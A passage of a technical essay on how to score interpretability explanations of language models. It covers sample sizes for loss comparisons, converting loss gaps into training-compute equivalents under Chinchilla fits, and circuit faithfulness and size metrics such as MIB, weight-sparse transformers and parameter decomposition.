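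Miller writes about scores on test questions and gives no figure for the spread of losses on single tokens. The calculations here assume a standard deviation of 3 nats, which is plausible because the loss is near zero on a predictable token and can exceed 10 nats on a surprising one. They also assume at first that tokens are independent. With 10,000 tokens, the standard error is then 0.03 nats, and a measured loss of 3.0 nats has an interval from 2.94 to 3.06.

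To plan a test, a researcher can turn the calculation around and ask how many tokens would reveal a difference of size δ. Miller's formula, in its simplest form, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the difference between the two scores. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the researcher measures the model on one text and the explanation on another, the variances add, so V is 9 + 9 = 18. For a δ of 0.1 nats, each needs about 14,100 tokens.

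Running both on the same text needs far fewer. Most of the spread comes from the text, since an unexpected surname is hard to predict for the model and the explanation alike. Subtracting the two losses token by token cancels this shared difficulty. If both have standard deviation s and their losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the paired difference is

V = 2s² (1 − ρ).

If we also assume a correlation of 0.95, V is 0.9 and about 700 tokens are enough, a twentieth of the previous number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing to gain statistical power "for free", and notes that V can fall to zero when the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. Pairing should suit interpretations particularly well, because the researcher implements the explanation by altering the model itself.

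Pairing losses token by token reduces the variance only when the target provides a second loss on every token, as a permitted gap or a weaker model's level does. With an absolute target of 3.0, the full variance of 9 remains, and the researcher needs about 7,100 tokens. The speedrun defines its target on one fixed set of tokens, so the measured loss of a given trained model has no sampling error.

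All these counts are too low, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. If a document is about an obscure chemical, many of its tokens will be hard to predict. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores in the same group. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, it was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. If the same factor applied to tokens in documents, the required number of tokens would rise about ninefold, to some 6,500 for the paired test and 130,000 for separate texts. The increase could be larger. With documents of 1,000 tokens each, a correlation of 0.01 between losses in the same document multiplies the variance by 11. Sampling short passages from many documents therefore reduces the error more than taking longer passages from a few.

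The software library *evalci* (2026) implements these corrections and describes all of its routines as decades old, but evaluators still often omit them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A researcher who planned a test using those standard errors would need roughly three to six times as many tokens as expected.

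Random replacements add another source of error. In causal scrubbing, repeating the test on the same text gives a different loss because the algorithm draws new inputs for the swaps. Miller's full formula includes a term for this randomness, σ²/K, where σ² is the variance between repetitions and K is the number of repetitions averaged for each score. More repetitions shrink this term but leave the variation between texts unchanged.

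None of this requires much text by current standards. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, for example, compares its model variants on the same 196,608 tokens. It counts training seeds, not tokens, as repetitions because its claims are about a design rather than one trained network. Similarly, in interpretability, more tokens can establish the loss of one explanation of GPT-2 small, but showing that a method reliably produces such explanations requires several networks or several runs of the method.

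A small enough test will detect no difference even when one exists, so failing to detect one doesn't show that an explanation meets the target. An equivalence test is better. The researcher fixes the largest acceptable difference in advance and checks that the plausible values of the difference lie within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes this approach to changes in a model's behaviour. If an explanation may be at most 0.1 nats worse than the model, the upper confidence limit on the gap must be below 0.1. Suppose the measured gap is 0.07. With 1,000 independent tokens and the paired variance of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03 and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.12, which is too high to show that the explanation meets the target. With 9,000 tokens, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the upper limit to 0.086, so the explanation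 meets the target.

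## Converting a loss gap into training compute

The same gap in loss takes more training to close in a strong model than in a weak one. To allow for this, a researcher can express the gap in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The researcher estimates how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the explanation's loss, then divides that by the compute used to train the model being explained. The result is the explanation's compute equivalent. An explanation with a compute equivalent of 10% predicts text as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute.

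### The compute-optimal scaling law

The conversion needs a curve that relates loss to compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one to over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, or weights. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test it. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss is

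L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the unpredictability of the text. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so the same budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

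αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows. N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and putting these back into the two terms gives the same power of C in both. The lowest loss for a budget C is then

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β),

where K is a constant. Solving for C and taking the ratio of two budgets removes K. If the model's loss is L_m and the explanation's loss is L_x, then

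compute equivalent = [(L_m − E) / (L_x − E)]^(1/γ).

The conversion depends only on how far each loss is above the floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values for α and β, γ is about 0.155 (0.154 using the rounded values in the body of their paper). Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance to the floor. When the gap is small, each 1% that an explanation adds to that distance corresponds to losing about 6% of the training compute.

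If a model has a loss of 2.0 and an explanation of it has a loss of 2.2, their distances from this fit's floor of 1.69 are 0.31 and 0.51. The formula gives a compute ratio of about 26, so the explanation has a compute equivalent of 4%. If the losses are 4.5 and 4.7 instead, the ratio is only about 1.6 and the compute equivalent is 64%.

The fraction of loss recovered ranks these two explanations in the opposite order. With a baseline loss of 10.8, the first recovers 97.7% and the second 96.8%, even though the first corresponds to losing nearly all the training compute.

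The formula also doesn't use a baseline. In the earlier example, an explanation of one layer of GPT-2 small raised the loss from 3.5 to 4.0 nats and scored between 60% and 93%, depending on the baseline. Its compute equivalent is about 21%. But the constants used to calculate that figure come from a different body of text and a different tokenizer, and the choice of constants can affect the result as much as the choice of baseline did.

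### How much depends on the fitted floor

Nobody can measure the floor directly. It is estimated along with the law's other constants, and the original fit was faulty because the optimizer stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, then refitted the same law. They got a floor of 1.8172 instead of 1.6934, and a γ of 0.178.

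With the new constants, a loss increase from 2.0 to 2.2 corresponds to a reduction in training compute by a factor of about 63 instead of 26. Rounding the floor to 1.82, a change of less than 0.003 nats, raises that factor to 66. The higher floor alone would raise the factor from 26 to 118, because a loss of 2.0 is then only 0.18 nats above the floor instead of 0.31. The larger exponent brings it back down to 63.

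Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their floor. If we move the floor by that amount in either direction and keep the other constants fixed, the factor ranges from 41 to 109. This range is a rough guide to the uncertainty, since a refit would also change the other constants, which could offset some of the effect.

The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the law to training runs on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the fitted constants imply a floor of 1.87. The next table gives the compute factor for both gaps under all three fits.

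| Fit | Floor | γ | From 2.0 to 2.2 | From 4.5 to 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.155 | 26 | 1.56 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.178 | 63 | 1.50 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.869 | 0.176 | 193 | 1.52 |

The last row estimates a different quantity, because a loss of 2.0 on C4 is not equivalent to a loss of 2.0 on Hoffmann and colleagues' text. It shows the error that can result from using constants from the wrong dataset. The first two rows describe the same experiments, so their disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the answer.

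Under all three fits, the gap near the floor is far more serious than the gap high above it. The fits give similar sizes for the gap high above the floor. For a strong model, however, the published constants determine the compute equivalent to little better than an order of magnitude. For example, a compute equivalent of 4% under one fit is 1.6% under another.

### Getting a better curve

The uncertainty grows when the model is much larger than the models used for the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most extreme curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed for a given loss. The true ranges are at least this wide,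 since the search could have missed more extreme fits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows.

The law has a good reputation for choosing how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that it works for this. But E, the loss floor, drops out of that calculation, so the law can give the right division even if its value for E is wrong.

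A developer can avoid most of the problem by training a series of smaller models on the same data as the large one. If the explanation's loss falls between the losses of two of these models, the required compute lies between theirs, and any smooth curve through the measured points will give about the same answer. The floor matters only if the explanation's loss falls outside the range of losses measured in the series.

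Using checkpoints saved during the large model's own training takes less compute, but it gives a biased curve. Training normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, on a schedule that runs to the planned end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model trained on the same number of tokens with a schedule planned to end there. Checkpoints therefore overstate the compute needed to reach a given loss, which makes the explanation's compute equivalent too high.

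Many models also don't lie on the compute-optimal curve. The compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train small models on far more because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, small models are cheap to run. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens has a loss of about 2.26 by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. An optimally sized model could reach that loss with 29% of the compute. If a researcher divides by the compute actually used, even a perfect explanation of the 1-billion-parameter model scores only 29%. The formula above uses the optimal curve to convert both losses into compute, so a perfect explanation scores 100%.

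### An autoencoder in GPT-4

The best-known result expressed in training compute comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations taken five sixths of the way through the network. For each token, the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from only the features that respond most strongly. When the team ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

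The same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss on the usual scale, where the baseline sets the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that scale because setting these activations to zero does so much damage that even a very poor explanation gets a high score. The activations they replaced are in the residual stream, which carries everything a transformer's earlier layers pass to its later ones.

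The 1.8% and 10% figures are compatible. Suppose that setting the activations to zero raises GPT-4's loss by 10 nats. The missing 1.8% is then 0.18 nats. With the γ from either Chinchilla fit, a 0.18-nat increase in loss corresponds to a tenfold reduction in training compute if the model's loss was roughly 0.35 to 0.42 nats above its floor, which is plausible for a model as strong as GPT-4. The team had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which are suitable for such a conversion, but the passage that reports the 10% gives neither the curve nor the losses.

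The result applies to one point in the network, with all of GPT-4's layers running as usual before and after it. Gao and colleagues also used passages of only 64 tokens, so the figure applies to prediction from little context. Later results expressed as training compute are hard to find, and most papers on sparse autoencoders report the change in loss or the fraction of loss recovered.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks that reporting a small rise in loss, or a recovery above 90%, misleads readers into concluding that an autoencoder captures nearly everything in a model. The autoencoder could miss half of the model's features, or even nine tenths of them, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. He considers the percentage worse because nobody can interpret it without the original loss and the baseline, which papers don't always give.

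He therefore prefers to ask how much compute would train a model with the same loss. He also suggests asking how many parameters a model would need to reach that loss if it trained on the same number of tokens as the original. OpenAI's 10% was the best result he knew of by the compute measure. He guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1% and 10% or worse, though he found most papers' figures hard to convert and could not rule out a result better than OpenAI's.

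He compares a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats with one from 4.5 to 5.0. A loss of 1.5 is below the floor in all three fits in the table, so none of them gives it a compute equivalent. The comparison still makes sense for a text with a lower floor, but someone would have to fit that floor first.

Bushnaq also warns that studying how features in different layers interact requires an autoencoder in each of those layers, which could degrade the model further. Under the scaling law, if a second autoencoder in GPT-4 added as many nats of loss as the first, the compute equivalent would fall from 10% to about 2%. This estimate doesn't depend on the floor, because the 10% figure already fixes the ratio of the first loss gap to GPT-4's distance above the floor. It is unclear whether the losses would add up this way, since the second autoencoder might discard much of the same information as the first.

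### Greenblatt's argument for 99%

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had argued for the same unit earlier, for safety reasons. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated how good an explanation has to be. Greenblatt proposed measuring the absolute loss of an explanation of a whole language model, then finding where that loss falls on the curve of loss against training compute.

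His reason was that the dangerous abilities of future models will be ones that weaker models lack. GPT-2 small's loss is already most of the way from that of a crudely ablated model to GPT-4's. An explanation could therefore recover most of GPT-4's loss without describing anything that GPT-2 small can't do. By his rough estimate, which he said he should double-check, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of the loss, relative to a baseline of single-token or token-pair frequencies, drops to the level of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. He concluded that an ambitious explanation of GPT-4 needs to recover something like 99%.

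The scaling law lets us check whether figures like these are reasonable. The table is for a model with a loss of 2.0 nats and a baseline of 5.7 nats, which is about the loss of a token-pair model.

| Fraction recovered | Explanation's loss | Compute equivalent, Hoffmann fit | Compute equivalent, Besiroglu fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.370 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 2.074 | 25% | 15% |
| 99% | 2.037 | 48% | 36% |
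| 99.9% | 2.004 | 93% | 89% |

An explanation that recovers 98% of the loss has the same loss as a model trained on a quarter of the compute or less. Greenblatt's 99% is, if anything, lenient, since more than half of the compute is still missing at that level. In 2024 he said he would bet that small changes to sparse autoencoders would not produce short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. In the table's example, recovering 75% of the compute corresponds to recovering about 99.6% or 99.7% of the loss.

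His test is also harder than the one used for OpenAI's autoencoder, because the researcher has to replace the model's parts with the behavior described in a human-readable explanation. Gao and colleagues' 10% measures how well the learned features rebuild the activations, whether or not anyone can interpret those features. Replacing the features with written descriptions of them would normally lose more performance.

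Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted that explanations need to reach close to 99%. He expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways, which would make such precision unattainable. He suggested scoring an explanation on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. The reply was that this only rescales the percentage and doesn't settle how high it has to be.

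Nanda also objected that some of the lost performance may come from clumsy ablation rather than from errors in the explanation. This problem is similar to the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. One of the sceptics answered that he would in principle accept retraining the rest of the model around the explanation.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. It inserts a trained autoencoder into a model and fine-tunes the model around it using a small number of extra weights. This closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap the autoencoder had caused and also improved other measures of performance. In the first example, halving the gap by lowering the explanation's loss from 2.2 to 2.1 raises the compute equivalent from 4% to 16% with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

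The autoencoder didn't change during the fine-tuning, so its features carried the same information. That supports Nanda's suspicion that some of the gap reflects a poor fit between the autoencoder and the layers around it. But the fine-tuned weights could have learned new ways to make up for information the autoencoder had discarded, in which case we would be crediting the explanation with abilities it doesn't describe.

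### Equal loss without equal ability

An explanation with a compute equivalent of 10% can't necessarily do everything that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can do. Among ordinary models, loss and ability tend to go together. For example, Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, but with a better split between parameters and tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. But these models reached their losses through ordinary training, while an explanation's loss comes from a damaged version of a stronger model.

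An artificial example shows that a model's loss can rise substantially without changing its abilities. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and we multiply all its probabilities by 0.82 and spread the remaining 18% evenly over the vocabulary. This adds about 0.2 nats to the loss on nearly every token, so the loss rises to about 2.2 and the compute equivalent falls to 4% or less. But the model's first choice at each position stays the same, so if it always writes its first choice, it will produce exactly the same text and keep all its abilities.

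The average loss is also 2.2 if the probabilities are unchanged on 98% of tokens, chosen at random, and the loss on the other 2% rises by 10 nats. At those damaged positions, the model gives the right token almost no chance. If a task needs 200 correct tokens in a row, the chance of avoiding every damaged position is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. A weaker model with the same average loss might complete the task quite often.

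Real explanations will fall somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from the average loss. In the dialogue, Nanda argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. He cited work on much smaller models, where the larger of them differed mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly. If that also holds for large models, a weaker model's extra 0.2 nats of loss come mainly from the hardest things the stronger one learned. An autoencoder's extra loss might come from somewhere else, such as rare names, and it might keep some abilities that no model with the same loss would have. Or it might lose the rare abilities first, as Greenblatt fears.

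Gao and colleagues' 10% figure is based on average loss, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 with the autoencoder can solve the problems that a model with a tenth of the compute can solve. A direct test would run the altered model and an ordinary smaller model of the same family and loss on the same tasks. Comparing their losses token by token would also show whether they predict the same tokens poorly.

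### Task performance as the yardstick

If loss is an unreliable guide to ability, researchers could measure ability instead, as Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, suggested in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. He wrote that performance on all text doesn't matter if an explanation is meant to cover a narrow task. He added that abilities relevant to safety may appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next. An explanation of the newer model could then have a fairly poor loss and still contain abilities the older model lacks.

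Greenblatt accepted the first point. Suppose, using his figures from the dialogue, that GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation that solves 40% must have captured something GPT-3.5 lacks, even though it reaches only 80% of GPT-4's score. The argument requires only a weaker model for comparison, without a scaling curve, floor or baseline.

But he expected 80% of the task score to be much harder to reach than 80% of the loss on web text. A working program needs many correct tokens, and a few bad errors can ruin it, as the example with 200 tokens shows. Writing one also uses much of the model's machinery, so explaining it may be about as hard as recovering 98% of the loss on ordinary text. He thought people might find it easier to explain how tasks are done when humans do them as well as models, but he saw the smaller amount of test data as a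 drawback. He doubted that Conmy's point about sudden abilities would make much difference.

Task scores are therefore better evidence that an explanation has captured a particular ability. The compute equivalent covers the whole range of text, and explanations that would fail every hard task can still get a partial score on it. Nanda has since come to rely more on tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges its work by progress on testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models.

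## Loss against the size of the explanation

A loss score means little without the size of the explanation, because a network used as its own explanation gets a perfect score on every measure described so far. For example, if the explanation of GPT-2 small is all of its weights, the explanation's loss equals the model's loss. The explanation therefore recovers 100% of the loss on any baseline and has a compute equivalent of 100%, but nobody understands the network any better.

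A size-loss curve plots the two against each other for one model. Write L(C) for the loss of an explanation C and |C| for its size, such as the number of connections it includes. The ideal curve is

L*(s) = the lowest L(C) of any explanation with |C| ≤ s.

This curve never rises as the size limit grows, because an explanation that fits within one limit also fits within any larger one. At the largest limit, the whole network is allowed as an explanation, so the curve ends at the model's own loss, or slightly below it if leaving out harmful parts lowers the loss.

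Researchers can use the curve to find the lowest loss for a given size, or the smallest explanation that reaches a given loss. In practice both answers are approximate, because there are too many possible explanations to test them all. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone allow 2^144 different circuits. Researchers therefore have to search, and a better search may find a smaller circuit with the same loss, so a measured curve is only an upper bound on the ideal one.

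### One circuit at one size

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task gives a single point on the curve of loss against explanation size. It consists of 26 attention heads. Some detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues used the logit difference as their score. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the full model's difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times that of the wrong name. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated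 names. The circuit's difference averaged 3.10, giving a faithfulness of 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

The fraction of loss recovered would be higher than that percentage, because a bigger lead hardly lowers the loss once the right name is far ahead. If only the two names count, a logit difference of d gives a loss of ln(1 + e^−d). If the model and the circuit each had their average logit difference on every prompt, the model's loss would be 0.028 nats and the circuit's 0.044. An even guess between the names has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and measured against that baseline the circuit would recover 98%.

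Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with about half as many heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, a faithfulness of at least 97%, so it is better than the larger circuit if judged only on size and faithfulness. The larger circuit may score lower because it includes two heads that reduce the logit of the right name.

They still prefer the larger circuit because it is more complete, meaning that it keeps matching the model when both lose the same parts. When they removed the three main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The larger circuit includes eight of these backup heads and the naive one includes none. Formally, if F is the average logit difference and M is the model, completeness requires

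|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. The larger circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole group of similar heads. But a search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score, and the naive circuit did about equally badly under that search.

### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in designing such a test, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. They found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

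They then retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of connections but had ablated whole heads, which changes what every later component receives from the head. Ablating a connection changes what only one later component receives. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. Scores fell when they took replacement values from single sentences instead of averages, or ablated at every token position rather than only those the circuit specifies. Across the variants, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The variant closest to the original hypothesis, which uses connections and specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

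The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. The percentage reached the tens of thousands on some prompts, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

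These choices also affect how large a circuit needs to be. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so its workings are known in advance. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves this information, so the smallest correct circuit can omit the connection, but replacing it with zero removes the information, so the circuit has to include it. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by the same kind of ablation the methods used.

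An ablation therefore supplies some information that the circuit would otherwise have to compute. In the indirect object test, averaging over sentences with the same structure preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads only have to determine which name. If the test used zeros instead of averages, the circuit would have to grow to include the components that predict a name at all.

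### Two scores for the whole curve

Comparing circuits at a single size can favour whichever method happens to do well there. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore test each method at many sizes. A method first ranks the network's connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top share k of them, for ten values of k from 0.001 to 1, and measures the faithfulness of each resulting circuit C_k:

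f(C_k) = [m(C_k) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

N is the full network, ∅ is the network with everything ablated, and m is the logit difference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to an altered version of it. The formula has the same form as the fraction of loss recovered, with m in place of the loss.

Two areas summarise the results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1:

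CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. The following example uses two invented methods, tested at fewer sizes to keep the arithmetic short.

| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

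To estimate an area, multiply the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends, then add up the results. For method A,

CPR = 0.1×0.3 + 0.1×0.7 + 0.3×0.85 + 0.5×0.95 = 0.83,

CMD = 0.1×0.7 + 0.1×0.3 + 0.3×0.15 + 0.5×0.05 = 0.17.

The same calculation for method B gives a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.17. The methods tie on CMD because B overshoots the model at some sizes and A falls short at others. B does much better on CPR because overshooting raises that score.

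Mueller and colleagues use the two scores to measure different things. CPR rewards finding the parts that help the model do the task, and CMD rewards reproducing what the model does, including the effects of parts that hold it back. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly identifies harmful components will get a worse CMD, because including them in its circuits lowers faithfulness. The objection has some force for small circuits. A circuit that includes the heads working against the right name before most of the heads working for it will behave differently from the model, even if every head in it matters.

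For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random rankings have a CMD of 0.75. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, gets 0.03 when it estimates the effect of substituting activations from altered prompts and 0.29 when it uses average activations instead. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the benchmark ablates with altered prompts. Rankings of whole components do worse, with a CMD of 0.38 for the corresponding method, because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare newer methods, and reports that the ranking method RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two.

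Both areas weight each range of circuit sizes by its width, so circuits with more than half of the connections determine half of the score, while circuits with 1% or less determine about 1% of it. Suppose one method matches the model exactly with 0.1% of the connections and another needs 1%, and each has a faithfulness of zero at smaller sizes. The second method needs a circuit ten times as large, but its CMD is only 0.009 worse. For someone who wants a circuit small enough to read, that tenfold difference probably matters more than any difference between circuits with over half of the connections.

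### Pruning to a target loss

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead fixed the loss and minimised the size of the explanation. They wanted models whose circuits would be small to begin with, so they trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

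They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set, which calls for ".add", or a string, which calls for "+=". In a third, it has to write one closing bracket or two, depending on how deeply the lists are nested.

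For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss of 0.15. That is the loss of a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 0.86, while a coin toss between the two continuations has a loss of 0.69. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It attaches an on/off switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. A node that is off outputs its average over the training data, at every token and for every prompt.
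2. It trains the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that is on. An abrupt switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
3. It adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target.
4. It rescales and shifts the circuit's final logits to correct badly calibrated confidence.

The search has many settings, so the team tuned them by running it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

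They compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same loss on the training distribution, and measured circuit size by the number of edges, which are nonzero weights connecting two nodes. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The ratio was roughly the same at every target loss they tried, so it depends little on their choice of 0.15.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second distinguishes double from single. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. The bracket circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging over the whole context, so the team predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

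The factor of 16 has some weaknesses. Gao and colleagues can only compare the smallest circuits their search finds. If the search works less well in dense models, where useful information is spread over more nodes, part of the factor reflects the search. Tuning the search separately for each model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The team also writes that it is unclear whether rescaling the logits is principled. And replacing unused nodes with averages is an easier test than causal scrubbing. In early experiments, circuits that still worked when unused nodes took values from other texts were much harder to find. The team also tested the converse by removing a circuit from the full model, which severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

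Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the model's loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, but the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

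The circuits also explain the sparse models rather than the dense models people use. As a first step towards explaining dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed a "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

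### Active subcomponents in an ordinary model

Goodfire, an interpretability company, starts from a trained dense model and leaves its weights as they are. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each piece, or subcomponent, detects one pattern v_c in the incoming activations and writes one pattern u_c to the output. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lowers these importance values to keep the explanation small. It also lowers the KL divergence between the original model and versions in which unimportant subcomponents are weakened or removed. Some versions weaken them at random, and others weaken them in the most damaging combination an optimiser can find.

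The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The next table shows the loss when different sets of subcomponents stay on. The last column gives the share of its total training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
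|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last three rows are points on a curve of loss against size. Raising the threshold leaves fewer subcomponents on and increases the loss. The first of these rows is the fairest single result for the explanation with 205 subcomponents per token, which increases the loss by 0.23 nats. The 26.9% figure is for a much larger explanation, because random strengths leave each unneeded subcomponent on at half strength on average.

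Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% with the 10% that OpenAI's autoencoder recovered in GPT-4. Their test is more demanding in one respect, because they replaced all the weight matrices between the embeddings and the output, while the autoencoder replaced the activations at one point. But their model is far smaller, and they acknowledge that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. Their percentages may also be too high because they were read from the model's own training run, a problem that applies to checkpoints generally.

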